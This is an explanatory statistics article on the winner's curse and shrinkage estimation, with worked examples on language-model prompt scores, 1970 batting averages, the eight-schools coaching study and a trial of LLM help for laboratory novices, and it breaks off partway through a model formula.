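# Combining many noisy evaluation and feedback signals without being misled by the best-looking ones

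## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high, and how shrinkage corrects it

Shrinkage is a family of statistical methods for estimating many quantities at once from noisy measurements. These methods move each candidate's measurement towards a value estimated from the other candidates' measurements, and they move it further when it is noisier. Statisticians have applied these methods to batting averages, school coaching programmes and website experiments, and more recently to the benchmark scores of language models.

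The methods matter most when someone measures many candidates and picks the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, even if every measurement was unbiased, because a candidate usually gets the top score partly through luck. This upward bias is called the winner's curse.

### Signals and true values

Take n candidates, which might be prompts, drugs or oil fields. Candidate i has a true value θᵢ, the average that its score would settle at if somebody repeated the measurement without limit. One actual measurement gives a signal

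xᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

in which the noise eᵢ averages zero and has standard deviation σ, the standard error. If the score is the share of m questions answered correctly and the true accuracy is p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)/m), so halving the noise takes four times as many questions.

Every signal in this model is unbiased. Measure candidate 7 again and again, and the average of x₇ comes out at θ₇. But that guarantee covers a candidate that one names before looking at the scores, and it does not carry over to whichever candidate happens to come first. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let k be the candidate with the highest signal and b the candidate with the highest true value. Then

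x_k − θ_k ≥ x_k − θ_b ≥ x_b − θ_b

The left inequality holds because θ_b is at least as large as θ_k, and the right one because x_k is at least as large as x_b. Since b does not depend on the measurements, the right-hand side averages zero over the noise, so the overstatement on the left averages at least zero. It averages exactly zero only if the highest signal always belongs to the best candidate, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. The proof does not require normal noise or independent errors.

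### How large the overstatement is

The simplest case to calculate is the one in which all true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal. The highest of n signals lies below some level v only if all n of them do, so if one signal has cumulative distribution F and density f, the highest has cumulative distribution Fⁿ and density nFⁿ⁻¹f. The average of that density has no general closed form, but computers integrate it easily. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the results for a standard normal distribution, which one multiplies by σ to get the overstatement:

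| Number of candidates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

The upward bias in the best score grows slowly as candidates are added. Going from 10 candidates to 20 adds a third of a standard error, and going from 100 to 200 adds about a quarter. Most of the bias comes from the first few candidates, so a modest search is not much safer than a large one.

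Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts for a language model and scores each on 200 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be 70 + 1.87 × 3.2, or about 76%, on average, so the developer will report an improvement of about 6 percentage points that does not exist.

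Real prompts differ in accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ = 3 pp around 70% (the true spread). The scores then vary because of both the true spread and noise, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), about 4.4 pp. The expected top score rises to 78.2%, but the expected true accuracy of the prompt behind it is about 73.8%, by a formula derived below. The top score therefore overstates that prompt's accuracy by 4.4 pp on average.

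Picking the top prompt was still a good idea here. It gained 3.8 pp over an average prompt, compared with the 5.6 pp that perfect measurement would have gained. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had published on the bias in 2007, also argues that the decision is fine and that the mistake is treating the winning estimate as a forecast.

### Auctions and decisions

The idea comes from the oil business. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Thaler, 1988), tried to explain why oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases year after year. Every company estimates how much oil a tract holds, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. *On Competitive Bidding*, which builds a formal model of such sales, quotes their conclusion that even if a company's estimates are right on average for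 all the tracts it bids on, they will tend to be too high for the tracts it wins. The model supports this claim and extends it well beyond the original setting. In a classroom version that Thaler describes, a teacher auctions a jar of coins, and the average bid usually falls well short of the jar's value while the winning bid exceeds it.

An auction has many bidders, each with one estimate of the same object. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the problem to a single decision maker who has estimates of many different objects and chooses the object with the highest estimate. They gave the resulting bias its second name, the optimizer's curse. The arithmetic is nearly the same, but the advice differs somewhat. A decision maker can see all the estimates and use them, while a bidder has to assume that rivals' unseen estimates are lower and cut the bid accordingly,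 as EconPort, an economics teaching site, recommends.

Smith and Winkler also calculated how the overstatement shrinks as the alternatives become easier to tell apart. They took three alternatives with true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, measured in standard errors. At Δ = 0 the top estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. At Δ = 1 the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time, but the overstatement is still 0.54. At Δ = 2 the figures are 92% and 0.21, and at Δ = 3 they are 98% and 0.07. The 2006 paper gave the overstatement at Δ = 1 as 0.22, which made it seem to fade quickly. In *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation, but Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still reproduce them.

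Shared errors reduce this bias. Estimates for several ways of developing one oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there, and a wrong guess moves all of them together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will pick it. If the errors always agree, that chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

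For normal errors with correlation ρ between any two candidates, one can write

eᵢ = σ(√ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ)

where c is common to all candidates, uᵢ belongs to candidate i alone, and all of them are independent standard normals. The common part averages zero and has no influence on which candidate comes first. Only the individual part is subject to selection, so the overstatement shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ). Twenty equally good prompts that answer the same 200 questions share the luck of an easy or a hard set. If that produces a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls from 6 pp to about 4.3 pp. The factor is exact only when the true values are equal. With a true spread of 3 pp, the same correlation cuts the overstatement from 4.4 pp to about 2.6 pp, which is a steeper reduction.

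Averaging over many decisions removes the noise but not the bias. The 2026 post considers a decision tree in which somebody chooses between two options in each of many situations, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree. Each choice between two equally good options with independent errors overstates the value by 0.56 standard errors on average. These biases are all upward, so they don't cancel, and the estimate for the whole tree is very precise but too high.

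### The posterior mean

Correcting a top score takes one further ingredient, an assumption about how the true values are distributed before anybody sees a particular signal. This is the prior. In the simplest version it is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the density of the signal, which gives

p(θ | x) ∝ exp[ −(x − θ)²/(2σ²) − (θ − μ)²/(2τ²) ]

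The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the result is another normal distribution, and its mean lies where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − θ)/σ² = (θ − μ)/τ², and solving for θ gives the posterior mean:

θ̂ = μ + w(x − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The data weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the candidate's own signal. If the measurement is very precise, w approaches 1 and the estimate stays close to the signal. If the candidates' true values hardly differ, w approaches 0 and every estimate moves toward the common mean. When the noise and the spread of true values are equal, the estimate is halfway between the signal and the common mean.

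For the 20 prompts, w is 9/(9 + 10.5), or 0.46. A top score of 78.2% is 8.2 pp above the mean, and 0.46 of that distance is 3.8 pp, which gives the 73.8% stated earlier. The estimate is also more precise than the raw score, with a standard deviation of σ√w, or about 2.2 pp instead of 3.2 pp.

A drawback of shrinkage is that, for any one candidate with a fixed true value, the posterior mean is biased towards μ. A prompt with a true accuracy of 76% would receive an average estimate of 72.8% over repeated tests. Smith and Winkler defend this because posterior means are unbiased given the signals, which are what one has when choosing, whereas raw signals are unbiased given the true values.

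### Selection after shrinkage

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, so picking the highest of those should bring the same problem back.

It does not, provided the prior is right. Write X for the full set of signals, and let k be any candidate chosen by looking at X. Once X is fixed, k is fixed too, and so is θ̂_k. Therefore

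E[θ_k − θ̂_k | X] = E[θ_k | X] − θ̂_k = 0

because θ̂_k is by definition the expected true value of candidate k given the signals. Averaging over all possible X leaves zero. The argument never uses the fact that k came first. It holds equally for the bottom candidate, for the whole top ten, or for every candidate above some threshold, and it holds for 20 candidates or 20,000. Someone who reports posterior means needs no further correction for having searched.

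Shrinkage removes the selection bias only if the analyst's assumed prior, which is used to compute θ̂_k, matches the actual distribution of true values, which determines E[θ_k | X]. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* illustrates this with an extremely wide prior, under which w is almost 1 and the posterior means are practically the raw signals. Raw signals are normally biased after selection, but these posterior means would be unbiased if true values really were so widely spread, because the highest signal would nearly always belong to the best candidate and there would be no bias to remove. If an analyst assumes a wide prior out of ignorance and the true values are actually close together, the bias is still there and the posterior means barely correct it.

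In the prompt example, suppose the true spread is 3 pp but the analyst assumes 10 pp. The data weight is then 0.90, and the average top score shrinks only to 77.5%, leaving 3.7 of the 4.4 pp of overstatement. An analyst who assumes 1 pp shrinks the score too much, reporting 70.7% for a prompt whose expected accuracy is 73.8%. The prior can also have the wrong shape, such as a single bell curve when the true values fall into two clusters.

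Fresh data avoid the need for a prior. If the developer chooses a prompt on one set of questions and scores it on another, independent set, the second score is unbiased because its noise did not affect the choice. But if the held-out questions must come from the original 200, splitting them into two halves raises the standard error on each half to 4.6 pp. The chosen prompt's true accuracy then averages 73.1% instead of 73.8%, and the reported score has an error of 4.6 pp, about twice that of the posterior mean.

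### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If all candidates have the same standard error and the same prior, shrinkage changes how well we should expect the winner to do, but not the ranking. Each estimate is μ + w(x − μ), with the same μ and the same positive w, so a higher signal x always gives a higher estimate.

When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change their order. Suppose the prior mean is 70% and the true spread is 5 pp, and one model scores 85% on 20 questions while another scores 78% on 500. With standard errors calculated at 70% accuracy, the short test has σ of about 10.2 pp and a data weight of 0.19, so 85% shrinks to about 73%. The long test has σ of about 2 pp and a data weight of 0.86, so 78% shrinks only to about 77%, which puts the second model ahead. Under this prior, even a perfect 20 out of 20 would shrink to just under 76%, still below the second model's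 estimate.

These reversals improve the choice on average. By the argument about conditioning on X, the expected true value of the candidate a rule picks equals the average posterior mean of its picks, and no rule can make that average higher than always picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean. As before, this assumes the right prior.

Ben-Haim asks where such distributions come from and offers a method that doesn't need one. The decision maker chooses a lowest acceptable value q and prefers the candidate with the largest (x − q)/σ, the number of standard errors by which the estimate could be too high before the candidate's true value fell below q. With q at 70%, this ratio is 3.9 for the model with 500 questions and 1.5 for the model with 20, so the rule prefers the same model as shrinkage does. If q is above 76.25%, the preference reverses, because only the noisy model has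 much chance of exceeding q by a wide margin. The rule replaces the prior with a judgement about what is good enough, and it doesn't give a corrected estimate of the winner's true value.

### Estimating the prior

In most applications μ and τ are unknown, but we can estimate them from the signals. The average of the signals estimates μ. Their variance estimates τ² + σ², so subtracting the known noise variance σ² gives an estimate of τ². Empirical Bayes computes posterior means as though these estimates were the true values. The James–Stein estimator has the same form, although statisticians first justified it without any prior.

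The comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* include a puzzle about ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine have noisy labels, each equal to the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The noisy labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The puzzle is whether the box labeled 60 is a better choice than the certain 50.

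The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for τ². The data therefore get a weight of 0.07, and the estimate for the box marked 60 is 49.4 coins. By this empirical Bayes estimate, the certain 50 is narrowly the better choice. It is the right choice, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine boxes.

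The margin is less reliable than it looks, because a variance calculated from nine numbers is very uncertain. Its standard error here is about 36. If τ² were 41 instead of 5, the box marked 60 would shrink only to 52.9 and would look better than the certain 50. Empirical Bayes uses a single value of τ and so ignores this uncertainty. A full hierarchical model puts a prior on μ and τ, computes the posterior means for each plausible pair of values, and averages them, giving more weight to pairs that fit the signals better. Smith and Winkler's version shrinks towards a blend of the analyst's prior mean and the average of the observed estimates. Empirical Bayes and the full hierarchical model both give partial pooling, a compromise between separate estimates for each candidate and one common estimate for all. With hundreds of candidates they usually agree closely, because the signals then determine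 τ well. With nine boxes the hierarchical model gives wider uncertainty, and its answer depends noticeably on what the analyst assumed about τ.

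## Batting averages in 1970: the James–Stein estimator

The best-known demonstration of empirical Bayes comes from baseball. A batting average is a player's hits divided by his official turns at bat, or at-bats. It is written to three decimals, and .001 is called a point. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tried to predict 18 major-league players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their averages over their first 45 at-bats.

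They built the sample around Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter who had 45 at-bats by late April. The other 17 are all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on that date or a week later. The method required equal standard errors, hence equal numbers of at-bats. Efron and Morris wanted Clemente in the set because they expected an extreme player to be a hard case for shrinkage. Four of the 18 players show the pattern:

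| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

The three players with the best starts averaged .378 over their first 45 at-bats and .307 afterwards, so the winner's curse was large, at 71 points. Their shrunken estimates average .286, which is too low by only 21 points.

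### Stein's theorem

The obvious forecast for each player is his own average so far. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012), by Perlman and Chaudhuri, lists reasons statisticians trusted this kind of estimate, including that it is the best unbiased estimate and the maximum likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed data most probable). There is also a proof that, for a single mean, no other method has a lower expected squared error at every true value.

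In 1956 Charles Stein showed that this last property fails when somebody estimates three or more means at once and adds up the squared errors. Some other method then has a lower expected total, whatever the true values are. This is Stein's paradox. In 1961 James and Stein published a simple formula that achieves the improvement. For n independent normal signals with the same known standard error σ, and any fixed guesses μᵢ,

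θ̂ᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − (n − 2)σ²/S)(xᵢ − μᵢ), with S = Σ(xᵢ − μᵢ)²

Morris and Lysy (2012) note in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* that shrinking towards any constant vector, even one made of bad guesses, still improves on the raw signals. But bad guesses make S large, so the formula hardly moves the signals and the gain is small.

The proof is short if we measure everything in standard errors, so that σ = 1. Let the shift be c(xᵢ − μᵢ)/S and leave c open. The total squared error of the shifted estimates is

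Σ(xᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2c Σ(xᵢ − θᵢ)(xᵢ − μᵢ)/S + c²/S

The first term averages n. For the second, normal noise has the property that the average of (xᵢ − θᵢ)h(x) equals the average of the derivative of h with respect to xᵢ. The derivative of (xᵢ − μᵢ)/S is 1/S − 2(xᵢ − μᵢ)²/S², and summing over all n signals gives (n − 2)/S. The expected total is therefore

n − [2c(n − 2) − c²] · E[1/S]

The bracket is largest at c = n − 2, where it equals (n − 2)². Since 1/S is always positive, the saving is positive wherever the true values lie. With two means, the best c is zero and the saving disappears.

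### The factor as an estimate of the data weight

The proof uses no prior, but the formula has the same form as the posterior mean, with 1 − (n − 2)σ²/S in place of the data weight w. Efron and Morris explain the match by supposing that the true values come from a normal prior centred on the guesses with spread τ. Then S/(σ² + τ²) has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, and the reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(n − 2). So (n − 2)σ²/S averages σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is 1 − w. When the signals are spread out no more than noise alone would explain, S is small and the estimates shrink a lot. If the factor is negative, it pushes the estimates past the guesses, and replacing negative values with zero always lowers the expected total error.

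Usually nobody has a good guess in advance, and the natural target is the average of the signals. Dennis Lindley suggested this version:

θ̂ᵢ = x̄ + (1 − (n − 3)σ²/V)(xᵢ − x̄), with V = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Estimating the centre uses one degree of freedom, so n − 2 becomes n − 3 and the method needs at least four means.

Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, illustrate why so few means are not enough. In a plot of true values against their signals, the raw estimates correspond to the line that best predicts signals from true values. But the task is to predict true values from signals, which requires a different, flatter line. With only two points, both lines pass through both points and coincide, so there is nothing to gain. The picture is only a guide, because the lines already differ with three points, while the grand-mean version of the estimator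 needs four.

### The formula on the baseball data

The standard error of a batting average depends on the player's ability, so Efron and Morris transformed each average y into x = √45 · arcsin(2y − 1), which has a standard error close to 1 for any realistic hitter. Clemente's .400 becomes −1.35 and Munson's .178 becomes −4.70.

The 18 transformed scores average −3.32. (The 1975 paper prints −3.275, but its estimates fit −3.32.) The scores' squared distances from that average add up to V = 18.96. The shrinkage factor is 15/18.96 = 0.791, which leaves a weight of 0.209 on each player's own score. Clemente's score is 1.97 above the average, so his estimate is −3.32 + 0.209 × 1.97 = −2.91, which transforms back to .290.

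On the original scale, these figures correspond to a standard error of about 66 points and a true spread of about 34. The evidence for any true spread is weak, since V would average 17 if all 18 players were equally good. The simpler calculation used for the boxes of gold coins subtracts the noise variance from the observed variance. This is equivalent to replacing n − 3 with n − 1, and would have given a data weight of only 0.10.

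On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw scores and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates, a reduction of 71%. In batting averages, the typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 65 points to 35. J. W. Tukey had told a statistics meeting in 1972 that such methods would reduce error by no more than 10% in practice. The later averages are noisy because some players had few at-bats left, but Efron and Morris point out that this noise adds equally to every method's error and so makes the better method's advantage look smaller than it is.

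Most of the gain came from the common mean, because a player's own record of only 45 at-bats adds little to it. Forecasting the overall average for all 18 players would have produced a total error of about 5.7. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) also remarks on how well that crude forecast does.

One set of 18 players is weak evidence for a general method, although Efron and Morris say the examples in their paper were the first and only ones they tried. Brown (2008) later field-tested several methods in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, and the raw average was the worst predictor in every situation he considered.

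Requiring equal standard errors limits where the method applies. Efron and Morris extended it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities of El Salvador, where sample sizes differed widely. The city with the highest rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Its estimate shrank to 3.5% above, which dropped it from first place to twelfth. The estimate for the second-highest city, 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, shrank only to 19%, which moved that city into first place.

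### Total error and the single player

In units of σ², the expected total error of the James–Stein estimates is at most

n − (n − 2)²/(n − 2 + Σ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²/σ²)

compared with n for the raw signals. If every guess is exactly right, the total is 2, however many means there are. For the grand-mean version, n − 3 replaces n − 2 and the average true value replaces the guesses. If the players' later averages were their true values, this bound would be about 7.1 for the baseball data, against 18 for the raw scores, so the observed 5.01 involved some luck but not much.

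The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for any one player can be worse. In 1970 shrinkage moved 15 of the 18 estimates closer to the players' later averages but made the estimates for Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez worse.

The estimate for a single player can be much worse than that. Suppose one true value lies d standard errors from the centre and all the others lie on it. S is then around n + d², and the formula moves the exceptional player by roughly nd/(n + d²). This shift is largest at d = √n, where it equals √n/2 and its square is n/4. Efron and Morris give the same limit, with an expected squared error for one component of up to n/4 times that of the raw signal. For 18 players the worst case is 4.60 times, but it requires a hitter with a true average of around .570, well beyond any real player.

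Suppose a shrunken estimate gives a fixed weight w to a player's observed average, and his true average is d standard errors from the group mean. The expected squared error is then w² + (1 − w)²d², compared with 1 for the unshrunken average, so shrinkage helps when d is less than √((1 + w)/(1 − w)). For w = 0.209 the limit is 1.24 standard errors, which means shrinkage helps any player whose true average is between about .186 and .347. Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season, almost exactly at the upper limit.

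### Exceptional players

Pericchi and Perez call the forecast for Clemente very poor and, following Efron, call the general difficulty the Clemente problem. The formula moves every player the same proportion of the way to the mean, so the best player moves furthest. Assuming a larger true spread does not solve this, because it reduces the shrinkage for ordinary players just as much.

Clemente's forecast of .290 was 56 points too low and his raw .400 was 54 points too high, so the two were about equally far off. The objection is stronger when an error about the exceptional candidate does more harm than an error about an average one. A team choosing whom to sign cares mainly about the top of the list, but a sum of squared errors gives all 18 players equal weight.

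Efron and Morris responded with limited-translation estimators, which use the James–Stein estimate but cap how far it can move a value from the raw signal. One version, with a cap of 0.68 standard errors, reduces the worst-case error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the expected saving. Clemente's estimate becomes .351, only 5 points from his later average.

The cap also limited the correction for players who had merely been unlucky. Munson started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, but the capped version raised it only to .218. Over all 18 players, the cap increased the total squared error from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser cap, which keeps 90% of the expected reduction in error, gave a total of about 4.5, better than full shrinkage. With so few players, these differences depend mostly on two or three men, so the data don't show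 which cap is best.

A cap is an ad hoc fix, and Pericchi and Perez derive similar behaviour from the prior. A normal prior makes true values far from the mean extremely improbable, so it pulls estimates toward the mean in proportion to their distance from it. A double exponential prior has heavier tails, and its pull levels off, much like a cap. A Cauchy prior has still heavier tails, so its pull fades at great distances and the estimate approaches the raw signal. Near the mean, both heavier-tailed priors shrink estimates slightly more than the normal prior does. Pericchi and Perez report that sensible versions of these priors beat the James–Stein estimator on the 1970 data, and that their 80% prediction intervals include Clemente's later average, while those from the normal prior do not. But Efron and Morris deliberately included an exceptional hitter in this sample, so it favours priors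 that allow for one.

### Who belongs in the comparison set

Stein's theorem holds even when the means have nothing in common. In a 1977 article, the same two statisticians added the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. The theorem still holds for the 19 quantities together, although nobody thinks cars carry information about hitting.

Vassend and colleagues suppose that 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, and point out that the result depends on how one codes the data. Someone could just as well record that 60% are domestic. If the sample contains 45 cars, so that the standard errors match, the grand-mean formula gives these results:

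| Comparison set | Data weight | Estimate for Clemente | Players' total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 players | 0.21 | .290 | 5.0 |
| Players and foreign cars (40%) | 0.29 | .306 | 5.3 |
| Players and domestic cars (60%) | 0.60 | .350 | 8.3 |

The cars increase V, which raises the formula's estimate of the true spread, so every player's average shrinks less. Clemente's estimate happens to improve, but the estimates for the players as a group get worse. The two codings also give inconsistent estimates for the cars, 31% foreign and 47% domestic, which should add up to 100%. Recoding one player's hits as outs would cause the same trouble with baseball data alone.

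None of this conflicts with the theorem, which guarantees some improvement over the raw signals for any set and any coding. The size of the improvement depends on how close the true values are to the target, and therefore on whether the set makes sense. According to Vassend and colleagues, Perlman and Chaudhuri go further and hold that one should not shrink at all without prior information that singles out a target.

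A workable rule is to group candidates that one could not have ranked before seeing the signals. Clemente arguably did not belong with the other 17 under this rule, because Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptional. A group of established leading hitters would have had a higher mean, so his estimate would have fallen less. His earlier seasons justify putting him in that group, but his .400 start does not, because the same lucky hits would then raise both his own average and the mean it is pulled toward.

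## Few groups: coaching in eight schools and AI help in a biology laboratory

The James–Stein formula gave 18 batting averages a data weight of 0.21, although the evidence for any true spread among those players was weak. Many comparisons have fewer groups and unequal standard errors. The true spread τ is then hard to estimate, yet it determines how far every estimate shrinks.

The standard example is Donald Rubin's 1981 analysis of randomized experiments at eight New Jersey high schools. Each school tested coaching for the verbal part of the SAT, a college admissions test scored from 200 to 800. Eight points correspond to about one more correct answer. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) returns to this example.

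| School | Raw effect | Standard error | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8 | 8 |

### When the estimated spread is zero

Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance, as with the boxes of gold coins, fails here. The eight raw effects have a variance of 109, but their squared standard errors average 166. The difference is −57, and since a variance can't be negative, the estimate of τ² becomes zero. Allowing for the unequal standard errors also gives an estimate of zero. The precision-weighted mean effect is 7.7 points, and the squared distances from it, each divided by its σ², add up to 4.7, which is less than the total of about 7 that chance alone would produce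 if coaching worked equally well in every school.

With τ = 0, empirical Bayes gives each school's own result zero weight, so all eight estimates become 7.7, with a standard error of 4.1. There is no reason to believe that coaching had exactly the same effect in all eight schools, and the data don't show that it did. If the true spread were 10 points and every school had a standard error of 11.5, which is typical of this set, the subtraction would still give zero in about 22% of repeated experiments. With a true spread of 5 points, it would do so in about 45%.

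### Averaging over the spread

The full hierarchical model averages over τ instead, which requires a weight for each value. Given τ, each raw effect yⱼ is normal around the common mean μ with variance σⱼ² + τ². If all values of μ are equally likely in advance, integrating μ out gives

p(τ | y) ∝ p(τ) · √V · Π (σⱼ² + τ²)^(−1/2) · exp[ −(yⱼ − μ̂)² / (2(σⱼ² + τ²)) ]

where μ̂ is the mean of the effects weighted by 1/(σⱼ² + τ²), and V is one divided by the sum of those weights. The part after p(τ) measures the support that the data give to each value. For the eight schools it falls slowly:

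| True spread τ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, relative to τ = 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Estimate for school A | 7.7 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 21.0 |

A spread of zero has the most support, but a spread of 5 has nearly as much and raises school A's estimate by 2 points. With a flat prior on the spread τ, school A's estimate averaged over all values of τ is 11.4 points, which agrees with the 11 in the table of schools. This average must exceed 7.7, the estimate at zero spread, because the spread can't be negative and any positive spread raises the estimate. School A's posterior standard deviation is 8, twice the standard error under zero spread.

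The choice of p(τ) matters with eight groups. A half-normal prior with a scale of 5 points, which makes spreads above 10 improbable, lowers school A's estimate to about 9. A prior that is flat on the variance τ² instead of on τ gives more weight to large spreads and raises the estimate to about 15. A prior proportional to 1/τ breaks the calculation, even though it looks uninformative because it is flat in log τ. The data's support for τ stays above zero as τ approaches zero, so multiplying it by this prior gives a curve with infinite area near zero, which puts all the posterior probability on a spread of zero.

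The estimates for school A therefore range from about 9 to about 15 points, depending on the prior. Even the highest is 13 points below the raw estimate of 28. An analyst with this few groups should state the prior on τ and try at least one other.

### Pooling in place of multiple-comparison corrections

Eight schools allow 28 pairwise comparisons. Testing each at the 5% level would often produce a significant difference by chance, so analysts usually apply a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which widens every interval but leaves the estimates unchanged. School A's estimated effect would still be 28 points, and it would still be biased upward.

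Gelman and colleagues (2012) argue that a hierarchical model usually makes such corrections unnecessary. When two groups have the same standard error σ, shrinkage multiplies the difference between their estimates by the data weight w, but multiplies the standard deviation of that difference by only √w. The z-score, which is the ratio of the two, therefore falls to √w times its original value.

With σ = 11.5 and τ = 5, w is 0.16, and a raw z-score has to reach 4.9 before the shrunken one passes 1.96. With τ = 10, it has to reach 3.0. A Bonferroni correction for 28 comparisons requires 3.1 in both cases, because it depends on the number of comparisons and not on how much the groups differ. The hierarchical model becomes less strict as the groups differ more. When Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across US states, which differ a lot, the model supported more confident comparisons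 than the official correction did.

They also simulated the eight-school experiment 1,000 times for each of two true spreads, counting how many of the 28 comparisons came out significant and how many of those had the right sign:

| True spread | Analysis | Significant | Right sign among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 | Hierarchical | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
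| 10 | Hierarchical | 3% | 96% |

At a spread of 5, the separate estimates produced about 2,000 claims over all the simulations, more than 700 of them in the wrong direction. The hierarchical model produced about 140, of which about 15 were wrong. It also produced far fewer correct claims, about 125 compared with over 1,200 from the separate estimates. The true effects came from a normal distribution, as the hierarchical model assumes, so the model may do worse on real data.

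The argument assumes that true effects are rarely exactly zero, and Gelman and colleagues accept that this fits some fields badly. They think methods that limit the share of false discoveries may make particular sense in genetics, where a few real effects sit among thousands of zeros. They also discuss a survey in which 52% of the children of very attractive parents were girls, compared with 44% for other parents. The p-value was 0.015, but they count about 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made, and the result is not significant at the corresponding Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. This is a sensible answer because true differences in sex ratios are typically under 1 percentage point.

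A hierarchical model guards against being misled by the best-looking result because it assumes the groups' effects come from a common distribution. Running many separate Bayesian tests doesn't give this protection. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) calls the status of such repeated tests unclear and recommends a hierarchical model. With only a few groups, the prior on τ, the standard deviation of effects between groups, partly determines how strongly the model pulls the estimates together.

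### Language models and novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners carry out the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had to combine results from five laboratory tasks, some of which had very few successes. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used an LLM.

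The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and production of a harmless virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the LLM group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference is not significant (P = 0.76). One more success in the LLM group would have made the rates nearly equal.

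Single tasks had more successes. The rates below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | LLM group | Internet group | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
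| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

The highest ratio, for RNA measurement, has the widest interval and is based on 13 successes in total. If the five effects are converted to log odds ratios and treated as independent, their weighted squared distances from the mean add up to 2.3, less than the roughly 4 expected from chance alone. A point estimate of the true spread would therefore be zero, as it was for the schools.

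After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to all five tasks together. In outline, the one they chose gives participant i this chance of completing task j:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = αⱼ + βⱼLᵢ + uᵢ, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

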